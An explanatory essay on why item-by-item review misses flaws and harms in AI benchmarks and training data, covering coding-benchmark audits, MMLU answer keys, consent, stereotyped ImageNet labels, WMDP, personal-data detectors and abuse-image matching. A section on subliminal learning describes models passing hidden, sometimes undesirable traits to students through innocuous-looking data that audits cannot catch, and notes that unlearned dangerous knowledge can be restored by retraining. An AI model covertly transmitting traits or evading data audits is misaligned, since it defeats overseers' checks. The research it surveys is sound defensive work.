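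*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question-answering, shows how much an audit's result depends on which items are checked. An AI model audited 612 answer keys from three groups of questions without knowing which group each question came from, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key the model criticised. The criticism held up for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had got wrong, 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 drawn at random from those that every model had answered correctly. An auditor who saw only the first group would report that 61% of the keys were faulty.

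The 2026 result also gives a rough idea of what share of the flawed tasks the three developers missed. They missed at least 7% if all of the roughly 1,160 removals in 2024 were justified, and at least 12% if only half were.

Two of OpenAI's examples show why these flaws are easy to miss. One comes from pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. The report is a request for the diagrams that one tool draws to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the report. A model that writes a working solution but calls its function something else can fail because the test file cannot load. The import looks like any other at the top of a file, so to spot the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution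 by somebody who has never seen the original.

The other example is from the mathematics library sympy, where the function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which x^n leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the report, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed three reported problems in one change, and their tests cover all three, so a model that repairs exactly what this report describes fails. The report is clear and the tests are sensible, but a reviewer might need to look up the history of the change to find out why they don't match.

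OpenAI classifies the pylint test as "narrow" and the sympy test as "wide". Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the audited tasks and wide tests 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other flaws. In both examples, a failed attempt would have made the flaw easy to find, because the pylint error message names a function that the report never mentioned, and the sympy test fails on a case outside the report. OpenAI does not say whether its engineers saw the failed attempts, but the failures did determine which tasks they read.

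OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had been trained on some of the solutions. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The replacement benchmark lasted less than a year. In eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that models could solve rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. The audit found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

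Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They had training in the benchmark's goals, the known types of flaw and the awkward cases. They formed their own view from the report, the tests and the original solution before they could consult the filter's analysis or a record of a model's attempt. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

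The engineers read only flagged tasks, so their figure gives no information about the other 445. It may also include false alarms, because people who expect to find problems tend to report more of them, as in the mammography study. OpenAI does not mention mixing in unflagged tasks as a check. Asking the engineers for their own judgement first was a sensible precaution, since it made them less likely to repeat the filter's result.

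The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named these tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. A lenient test produces no failure to investigate, so a reviewer has to notice what the test leaves out.

### Answer keys that every model rejects

Models' answers can also help reviewers choose which multiple-choice questions to check. MMLU, a long-established benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, has well-known errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that experts re-checked, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

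Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on 1 December 2026 that compared AI models' answers with the MMLU answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models from three companies and picked out the 69 on which all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They could settle 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

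One of the questions is how buying an imported entertainment system affects a country's net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. An economist would probably spot the error in a few seconds if asked to check this question, but could easily approve it when reviewing several thousand.

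MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 69 disputed questions, and Yue and Vance found 29 more errors among the other 35. EconoTimes describes those 35 as not covered by the earlier review, so the MMLU-Redux experts may never have read them. If they did, they caught only 34 of the 63 wrong answer keys, or 54%.

The 5,406 questions included 85 whose answer keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The models unanimously rejected only 34 of those keys, so relying on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

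Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI-generated answers to the same medical question were often unanimous, and between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers on three benchmarks were wrong according to the key. On a much harder benchmark, the figure was 79%. Some of those keys may be wrong, but the formula for shared blind spots applies to models as well as people. Unanimous disagreement with the key is still a good reason for an expert to reread the question.

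### Why the second reading found more

In the coding benchmarks, experts passed faulty items when they read them without guidance. They found the faults when they used a model's failures to decide where to look, when they had a list of known defects, and when somebody checked their conclusions. The physics benchmarks fit the same pattern. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists read the models' responses alongside the questions and the reference solutions. They traced most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined to faults in the benchmark or its grading. On one set of physics questions, correcting or excluding the faulty ones raised a model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

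Reviewers can find some flaws only by reading the responses. An article from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grading program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". The question and the key are both fine, so a reviewer who reads only those finds nothing wrong, and b is 100%.

This was not a controlled experiment, because in 2026 OpenAI used twice as many engineers per task as in 2024, chose the tasks differently and added a second check. The extra engineers may account for part of the result. If engineers share no blind spots and each misses 70% of some type of flaw, three together will miss about 34% and six about 12%. Separating the causes would require a trial that gave similar engineers the same tasks, with and without the failed attempts.

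The reviewers may also have been too ready to find fault. A fluent, confident answer may persuade a physicist even if it is wrong, and a company whose model has failed a task has an interest in finding the task broken. But OpenAI had helped to make one of the benchmarks it criticised and had recommended the other, and anyone can check examples like the missing function name.

### From faulty tests to ethical problems

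These coding, physics and answer-key flaws all concern quality. A test that rejects a correct program misleads researchers about a model, but it doesn't expose or demean anyone. The same experts might do better or worse at finding ethical problems, depending on the problem.

Several experts would probably do better than one at finding problems that are visible in the item itself, such as a phone number or an indecent photograph, because the reader doesn't have to imagine a second solution to notice them. The clinicians' results support this. When the dataset is small and the problem is personal data, it is worth paying two or three experts to read every item independently and setting aside any item that even one of them objects to.

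I expect b to be larger for less obvious problems than it was in the software reviews. The 93 developers were given written criteria and an entry test, and they had no stake in any particular task, whereas ethics reviewers are often the dataset's own authors or their colleagues. If the reviewers all grew up in one country, they may all miss an insult from another. In the MANBench pilot, a reader from elsewhere would have added more than a sixth Chinese-speaking student. Some disagreements between readers from different countries will be about values, and in those cases it's not obvious that anyone has missed a problem.

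OpenAI went back to its faulty tasks because good models failed them, but an ethical problem, such as a stranger's medical history in a dataset, doesn't lower any score. The nearest equivalents to a failed test are complaints from the people affected, matches from a search for patterns such as identity numbers, and a trained model repeating material that should not have been in its training data. Most of these appear only after release. Before release, dataset makers can still use the other two aids by giving reviewers a list of known harms with real examples and having someone else re-examine a sample of what the reviewers passed.

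Adding more readers cannot help with a problem that leaves no trace in the item. A portrait copied from a family's holiday album can look exactly like one whose subject agreed to be in the dataset, so b is 100% for missing consent of this kind.

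## Which harms cannot be seen in any single item?

A reviewer could read every item perfectly and still miss several harms, including a lack of consent. A dataset can identify people through a combination of individually harmless facts, show a group in only one role, sort people into offensive categories, or spread the dangerous knowledge that its makers wanted to test for. A model can also learn from patterns in the data that people cannot read. All of these harms leave evidence, but an auditor has to look for it in records of where the items came from, statistics over the whole dataset, the behaviour of models trained on it, or records of how people have used it.

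### Missing consent

Prabhu and Birhane list six large datasets that contain pictures of people, including ImageNet, Tiny Images and Open Images, and report that none of the images in them were obtained with consent. People appear in about 18 million (23%) of the 79 million pictures in Tiny Images. The question of consent also arises for newer web collections such as LAION-5B and CommonPool, which contain billions of images.

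In Open Images, Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr without consent. They couldn't have learned this from the pictures, so they followed a link back to Flickr and checked with the uploader. If a dataset doesn't keep such links, nobody can check this later.

Dataset makers often rely on Creative Commons licences, under which photographers let others reuse their pictures. Such a licence covers the photographer's copyright, but the person in the picture may know nothing about it. This became a public controversy in 2007, when Virgin Mobile used a photograph of a schoolgirl in an advertisement. Creative Commons says that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

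Asking everyone pictured for consent is often impractical because many people appear by accident. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, by Yang, Yau and colleagues, examined the 1.4 million images of the ImageNet challenge, the part of the dataset that most researchers use. It found 562,626 faces, with at least one in 17% of the images, although only three of the 1,000 categories are about people. An update from ImageNet (2021) describes a version with blurred faces, which researchers can use to test object recognition with only a marginal loss of accuracy. Blurring reduces the harm by making people harder to recognise, but it doesn't mean they have consented.

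Evidence of consent is in the source records, which should give each item's origin, date and licence, and what the people in the item agreed to. If those records don't exist, an auditor can only report that consent is unknown.

### Harmless facts that identify someone together

Suppose a dataset of anonymous survey answers gives each person's postal district, date of birth and sex. In a city of a million people, a district might have 5,000 residents, about 39 people might share a date of birth, and half a million people are the same sex. None of these facts identifies anyone alone, but together they identify most people. If dates of birth are spread evenly over 70 years, each person can expect 5,000 ÷ (25,550 × 2), or about 0.1, other residents to match on all three. Roughly nine in ten people would therefore have no other match. Anyone with a list of residents that includes the same three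 details could put a name to most of the answers.

A reviewer reading the survey has no reason to think of the other list. The facts may also be spread over several items, as when someone mentions their job in one comment and their town in another.

A search engine can link a photograph to the person in it. Prabhu and Birhane ran reverse image searches on ImageNet pictures, including beach photographs taken without the subjects' consent, and report that they could easily identify the people in them. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Being identified is dangerous for some people, such as sex workers in countries where sex work is a crime. Prabhu and Birhane withheld the details to avoid drawing attention to the pictures, so their work shows that linkage is possible but not how often it would succeed.

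The risk can also grow after a review. When ImageNet was built in 2009, a reviewer who judged that strangers in its photographs were practically anonymous may have been right. But Prabhu and Birhane wrote in 2020 that face search had improved worryingly in the previous year.

An auditor can test in two ways whether people in a dataset could be identified. The first is to count how many people in the dataset share each combination of facts, and treat the unique combinations as risky. The second is to try to identify the people in a small sample with tools that anyone can buy. The second test intrudes on the people it is meant to protect, so it needs strict rules about who sees the results. Auditors need to repeat both tests as search tools improve.

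### Who appears, and in what role

Suppose a benchmark asks models to tell doctors from nurses in 400 photographs. Of the 200 doctors, 180 are men, and of the 200 nurses, 190 are women. Every photograph shows a real person with the correct job title, so a reviewer would accept all 400. But a model that judged only by sex would get 370 right, a score of 92.5%. The benchmark rewards a stereotype, and deleting any one photograph would hardly change that.

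A group can also be nearly absent from a benchmark. If 2% of the questions are in a regional dialect, a model that gets every one of them wrong can still score 98%. Reviewers who judge each question separately can't detect this, because the problem is how few dialect questions there are.

Checking items for accuracy can even make stereotypes worse, as *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) found in ImageNet. The dataset's makers searched the web for pictures of each category and paid workers to confirm that the pictures matched. For "Bahamian", search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, and the workers tended to agree only on those. The selected pictures mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

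Yang and colleagues also had workers record the apparent sex, skin colour and age of people in 139 categories, using 100 random images from each. People with dark skin made up an average of 6.2% of each category, but 66.4% of rappers and 34.5% of basketball players. They also made up 51.9% of first ladies, because most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama. Someone has to look into the reasons for figures like these.

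Díaz, Dev and colleagues, in *SoUnD Framework*, published in 2024, set out a way to plan such measurements for data without labels, such as text from the web. An auditor works through three questions:

- Who is in the data? The auditor looks for faces and personal data, then for signs of social groups, such as pronouns, dialect, skin tone or pitch of voice.
- What is in the data? This covers topics, sexual or violent content, and the places and dates the material comes from.
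- How do the two go together? The auditor checks which topics or images appear alongside which groups.

For each analysis, the auditor records the result, what they did about it, the likely effort, and whether the count came directly from the data or from a classifier, a program that guesses a property such as age. The source of the count matters because a classifier can have its own biases. Testing every combination of group and content would be unmanageable, so the framework starts with broad questions and moves to specific ones.

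Díaz and colleagues analyzed C4, a huge collection of web text, and found about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. Words for old age often appeared with "dementia", "degeneration" and "frail", and "ageing" with "wrinkles" and "anti-aging". A reviewer should pass an accurate and kind page about dementia care, but a model trained on little else about old people may still learn to associate them with illness.

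The framework sets no threshold for how much imbalance is too much. Díaz and colleagues argue that this depends on how the data is used and changes over time, and they say researchers still know little about how changing a dataset affects the models trained on it. Some groups are also hard to count. Non-binary pronouns are missing from the C4 results because nobody could reliably separate the singular "they" from the plural.

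Removing offending items can also make a group less visible in a dataset. In LAION-400M, a collection of images with captions, words such as "lesbian" often appeared with pornography. Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering out sexual content could delete nearly half the mentions of some identities. A reviewer who judged those items one by one might approve each deletion without noticing how many mentions were lost overall.

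### Offensive categories inherited from WordNet

ImageNet and Tiny Images took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet includes slurs, as a dictionary reasonably would, but there is no good reason to use them as labels for photographs of strangers.

When the ImageNet team chose its categories in 2009, it removed those that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many other offensive ones remained. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 50,000 workers then checked over 160 million candidate images. The workers saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched, without being asked whether the category should exist.

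A decade later, twelve graduate students read the names and definitions of all 2,832 person categories. They flagged 1,593 categories, which covered 600,040 images, about half of all the images in the person categories. They judged 438 of the flagged labels offensive in any context and 1,155 sensitive, meaning they could offend in some contexts (The Art Newspaper, 2019). The sensitive ones include "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist".

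A reviewer can spot a slur beside a photograph by checking that single item. Flagged labels applied to about one image in 24 across the whole of ImageNet, so a reviewer who was free to object to labels would have found one quickly. But a label like "Zen Buddhist" may be true of the person in the picture. The harm is in training a program to guess strangers' religion from their appearance, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice this when reading the list of categories than when checking one picture. There are also far fewer categories than images to check, 2,832 compared with nearly 1.2 million.

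The problem became obvious to the public in 2019, when the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford launched ImageNet Roulette, a website that showed people how a model trained on the person categories would label their own photographs. The ImageNet team had already begun its own study. It had suspended downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, and it announced its findings that September. In March 2021, the team reported that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset. The extra removals probably include labels that the students had judged inoffensive but that a photograph cannot show, such as whether someone is a philanthropist. The challenge set did not change, since its three person categories are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

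Tiny Images was withdrawn entirely instead of being repaired. Its makers had collected the pictures automatically in 2008, using nouns from WordNet, and the labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. They announced the withdrawal in a public letter on 29 June 2020, according to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems* (2020) reproduces their explanation that the dataset was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel pictures too small, for people to recognise the content easily. The makers therefore concluded that "manual inspection, even if feasible, will not guarantee" the removal of every offensive image.

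Later datasets can inherit the same categories. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 flagged categories in ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. CIFAR-10, which researchers had derived from Tiny Images, stayed in use after Tiny Images was withdrawn. An auditor should therefore read the list of labels and also find out where it came from.

### Tests that could teach what they measure

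Some benchmarks could cause harm through how people use them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help someone make such a weapon. Researchers can also use the questions to test "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest.

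The difficulty is that a thorough test of what an attacker needs to know could double as a syllabus. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one part of it. They then had experts and lawyers check the result:

1. Experts in each field flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team immediately excluded them.
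2. Two more experts judged every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those fields.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the team checked that publication would comply with American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods.

The team kept 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information in a private test set. That is about 7% of the 1,642 biosecurity questions in the public and private sets combined. The team also left out some information about how pathogens might spread from a deliberate release.

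This review was far more serious than those behind most ethics statements, because it had a specific target, several readers and a recorded result. But Li and colleagues do not report how often the experts disagreed, and in the first step each expert applied their own idea of what was risky. Outside specialists advised on which areas of biology to cover, but sensitive content was checked one question at a time. A reader may learn more from a set of questions arranged by the stages of an attack than from any single question in it.

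Benchmark scores can also be misused. Someone who wants help with an attack could use published results to choose a model, or use the questions to check whether retraining has restored knowledge that a developer removed. Li and colleagues concede that their unlearning method does not stop people from retraining an open model to do this. They also found that the two models they tested did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. They take this as a sign that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, which makes the benchmark more useful both to safety researchers and to anyone choosing a model for an attack.

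There is still a good case for publishing WMDP. Companies were keeping their tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers could neither check them nor work on solutions. Li and colleagues say that much of the riskier biology in the benchmark is easy to find online, and they judge that the areas they cover are "unlikely to cause significant additional risk". They may well be right, but this is a prediction about what other people will do, and rereading the questions would not test it. A record of how people use the benchmark would test it at least partly. But anyone can download WMDP, so its makers are likely to hear only about the uses people choose to publish. Giving the questions only to registered users would produce a better record, but it would exclude some legitimate researchers.

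### Signals that people cannot read

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
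2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, which means training it a little further. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A reviewer could read every number in the training data and find nothing to remove, but the student model trained on it names cats more often than it did before, sometimes with an answer like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Nief and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of their own datasets.

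Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, but only for a few animals in Qwen, a smaller open model. It did not appear when the teacher and student had started from different models. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move it towards the other in general, including in ways unrelated to those outputs.

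Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. In one of their tests with Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. When they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

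Later work suggests that subliminal learning is less limited than this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in small models while training all of their weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students named the target animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group, and the median increase among these students was 35 percentage points. When the designs differed, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a share above about 4%. Most of these models were far smaller than the ones Nief and colleagues used, so it is still unclear whether training all the weights would prevent the effect in larger models.

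Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the data by counting how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then making new lists of numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. In one family of models, students trained on these random lists showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in another family they showed only 5% to 36%. The random lists had no meaningful order, so whatever the students learned from them came from how common each number was across the whole dataset.

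The data can be ordinary text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference can pass through faithful paraphrases of such text, even text that contradicts it. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and by 18.1 points with contradictory text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, which another model scored. The student still picked up the scoring model's hidden traits, including undesirable ones.

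A dataset can pass on a trait only to a model that trains on it. The risk therefore applies to training datasets, benchmarks that come with training data, and benchmark items that end up in training data by accident, but not to benchmarks used only for testing. It is greatest when another model wrote the items, as is now common.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, say that standard data auditing would not catch the signal. An auditor can start with the source records, which should name the model that produced the data, and test that model for unwanted traits. The auditor can also train one student on the data and another on similar data from a neutral model, then compare their behaviour. This works best for traits the auditor has thought of. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related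 trait, such as a preference for a similar colour, more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for a single trait can miss the change.

Researchers are working on more direct methods. Hadley and Gultepe found that the changes the data would make to a model during training correlate with the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights, without using the training data. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to prevent the transfer require knowing the trait in advance.

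### Where to look for each harm

| Harm | Why reading items misses it | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent or licence | The item looks the same whether or not anyone agreed | Source records, including links, licences and consent forms |
| Linkage | The identifying facts are in other items or outside the dataset | Counts of unique combinations; attempts to identify people in a small sample |
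| Stereotyped roles and exclusion | Each item can be accurate, and missing people appear in none | Counts of who appears and with what; model scores for each group |
| Unsuitable categories | Reviewers check whether an item fits its label, not whether the label should exist | The full list of labels and its origin; the output of a trained model |
| Misuse | The harm depends on the user and on what the items reveal together | A review of the set as a whole; a record of who has it and how they use it |
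| Hidden signals | People cannot perceive the pattern | A record of which model produced the data; tests on that model and on models trained on the data |

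## Can automated filters and detectors make up for what reviewers miss?

Software can check every item in a dataset too large for anyone to read, and it applies the same test to each one. This makes up for some of what reviewers miss because they sample too few items or get bored. But a detector finds only the kinds of problem its makers planned for, and it may miss most of those. On RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned tobacco-company documents, recall ranged from 97% for the best detector of Social Security numbers to 10.5% for one attempt to find wrong labels.

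### Personal data in text

The simplest tool is pattern matching. A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, and a short rule can find every string of that shape. Part numbers and order codes can have the same shape, so some detectors also require a word such as "SSN" nearby. Names have no fixed shape, so detectors find them with entity recognition, in which a trained model uses the surrounding text to label words as names, places or dates.

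Larson and Leach tested four detectors on 1,773 pages that human annotators had marked. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, found 97% of the pages with a Social Security number. Google's detector found 93%, Amazon's 77%, and Microsoft Azure's 70%. At those rates, Azure would miss about 700 of the benchmark's 2,342 numbers and Presidio about 70.

Many of the misses came from the rule about nearby words. On some forms, the label is a column heading far above the number. In some biographical sketches, the number follows the person's name in brackets, with no label. A person would probably recognise both immediately. Dropping the rule would catch these numbers but also flag many more order codes.

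Coverage was a bigger problem than recall. The annotators had recorded eleven types of sensitive data, and all four detectors supported only two of them, Social Security numbers and ages. None supported place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religious affiliation or health status. Some of the tools can find addresses and telephone numbers, but they can't distinguish home details from office ones, and business letterheads are very common in these files. Health status and religious affiliation are also the two rarest types, so the detectors don't cover the types that random sampling is most likely to miss.

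Language models may eventually fill some of these gaps. Larson and Leach cite a 2026 evaluation, done partly on RVL-CDIP, in which the models' performance varied by type of data. For Social Security numbers, the models did worse than simple pattern matching. Larson and Leach decided to have people read all 400,000 pages.

### What the filters left in CommonPool

Nobody could do that with DataComp CommonPool, a training dataset released in 2023 with 12.8 billion images, each paired with the text that described it on a web page. Its makers collected the pairs from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, and ran filters to remove sexual and toxic material. They also ran a face detector, and the standard download program blurs any face the detector found. The release contains links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. The makers warned in the documentation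 that sensitive data was "highly likely" to remain.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined how much remained. By then, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times. The auditors worked with a random 0.1% of the dataset, which is still 12.8 million pairs, and downloaded the images in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. Their method had four steps:

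1. They ran optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in a picture into text a computer can search. They had compared four programs on 100 images, and the best one recovered 68% of the words.
2. They ran Presidio and keyword searches on the captions and the extracted text to flag possible personal data.
3. They inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.
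4. For some kinds of data, they used the confirmed count to estimate a total for the whole dataset.

The auditors had to check Presidio's results by hand because it often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers or bank account numbers. It reported government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images, many of them false alarms. But the auditors also confirmed real credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

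The estimate for résumés shows how the scaling works. A keyword search for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,634 images that the auditors could download. They discarded any that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news article matched the name and at least three other details, such as job title, city and university.

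The sample is one thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés in it imply about 168,000 in the whole. A count of rare items in a random sample typically varies by about its own square root, here 13. A standard 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, which gives a range of 143,000 to 193,000 for the whole dataset. Because Hong and colleagues made several estimates, they widened their intervals, and their range is 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure of at least 136,000 is the bottom of that range.

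The true number of résumés is probably higher. The OCR program missed about a third of the words in the test images, the searches were in English, and many real people have no public profile to match. If all 805 résumés that passed the first check were real, the estimate would be about 805,000. But 20 of the 168 were duplicates on image-hosting sites, so the number of people is somewhat smaller than the number of images.

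Some of these people had published their résumés themselves, but they did so to find work, which weakens the usual argument that self-published data is harmless. The résumés included dates of birth, disabilities, criminal records, passport numbers, and contact details for referees who may not have known that the document was online. Most of the résumés whose history could be traced were on the web before 2022, when few people would have expected anyone to train an image generator on them.

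### A hundred million missed faces

CommonPool's makers tested their face detector, SCRFD, before using it. They measured its recall at 90.5% and its precision at 75.9%, compared with 93.8% and 86.1% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition. SCRFD is free, and they may have considered it acceptable to miss about one face in ten.

Hong and colleagues checked the result by running Rekognition on 100,000 random images from the dataset. Rekognition detected at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had detected none. They looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854. Another 357 were drawings or cartoons, and 234 had no face. At that rate, SCRFD would have missed human faces in about 109 million of the dataset's 12.8 billion images. The auditors give a range of 100 to 119 million.

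That is a small share of the faces in CommonPool. SCRFD marked faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, roughly 29 times as many as the 854 in which it missed a real face entirely. Most of the missed faces were also tiny, at under 400 square pixels, and many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

This estimate is also a lower bound because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD blurred one face but not another. The errors may affect some people more than others. The missed faces were in darker images on average, and earlier research has found that such detectors work less well for some skin tones, though this audit did not test for that directly.

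Even a perfect face detector would leave people identifiable. Cameras often store hidden data in a picture, such as where it was taken, and CommonPool's download program saves this data. The auditors examined 5,000 images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of those also had a full name attached. The face filter also creates a risk. CommonPool lists the position of every face SCRFD found so that the faces can be blurred, and anyone who turns blurring off can use the list to extract those faces.

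### Matching images against known illegal material

Asking reviewers to look through a dataset for child sexual abuse material is the wrong approach, even when the dataset is small, because nobody should have to see such images. A dataset's makers can use hash matching instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of illegal images, so the makers can compare their own files' hashes with these lists without opening a picture.

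A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel of an image changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image, but still fails under larger changes. Larson and Leach, for instance, decided against perceptual hashes for finding duplicate documents because two scans of the same page often differed enough to produce different hashes.

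In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the results of such a search in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to about 5.8 billion images from the web. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of this dataset. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, says in a notice about the discovery that it had developed and used its own "rigorous filters" for illegal content before release.

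Thiel combined four methods. PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes found images already on lists of known abuse images. The other two methods can also find unlisted images. A nearest-neighbour search looked for images that a computer represents similarly to a known match, and classifiers scored how likely images were to be abusive. Together, the methods found many hundreds of known images and many new candidates, which outside organisations later verified. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse content themselves. They reported the links to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

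LAION (2024) puts the number of working links in Thiel's report at 1,008, or about one for every 5.8 million images in the dataset. Someone looking at random images would need to see about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding one, so no expert review of a sample could have found this problem.

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as the report came out and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day earlier, although the researchers had known for weeks or longer. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market". LAION could not recall existing copies, and the Stanford Internet Observatory points out that nobody controls the distribution of an open dataset whose images are hosted on thousands of other websites.

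In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already computed a hash for every image in 2023, to protect users against tampering, so it could compare its hashes with the supplied ones without visiting any of the links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The match counts for the three suppliers add up to 2,861. LAION doesn't explain the difference, but some images may have been on more than one list.

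LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and uses the figure to dispute claims of many thousands of such links. The bound covers only material that the suppliers already knew about and that matched exactly. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which miss resized copies, and no list includes an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's new candidates show that the dataset contained such unreported images. The true total may still be small, but hash matching can't establish that.

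Human Rights Watch also sent LAION 399 links to pictures that it said revealed private information about children. LAION found that only some of them did, but removed every match. These pictures were legal, so no list of illegal images would have included them. A researcher found them by looking specifically for children's personal data.

### Classifiers and rare content

LAION also had a classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Nearly all of the known abuse images scored above 0.95, but such images are so rare that using the score alone to find them is very inefficient.

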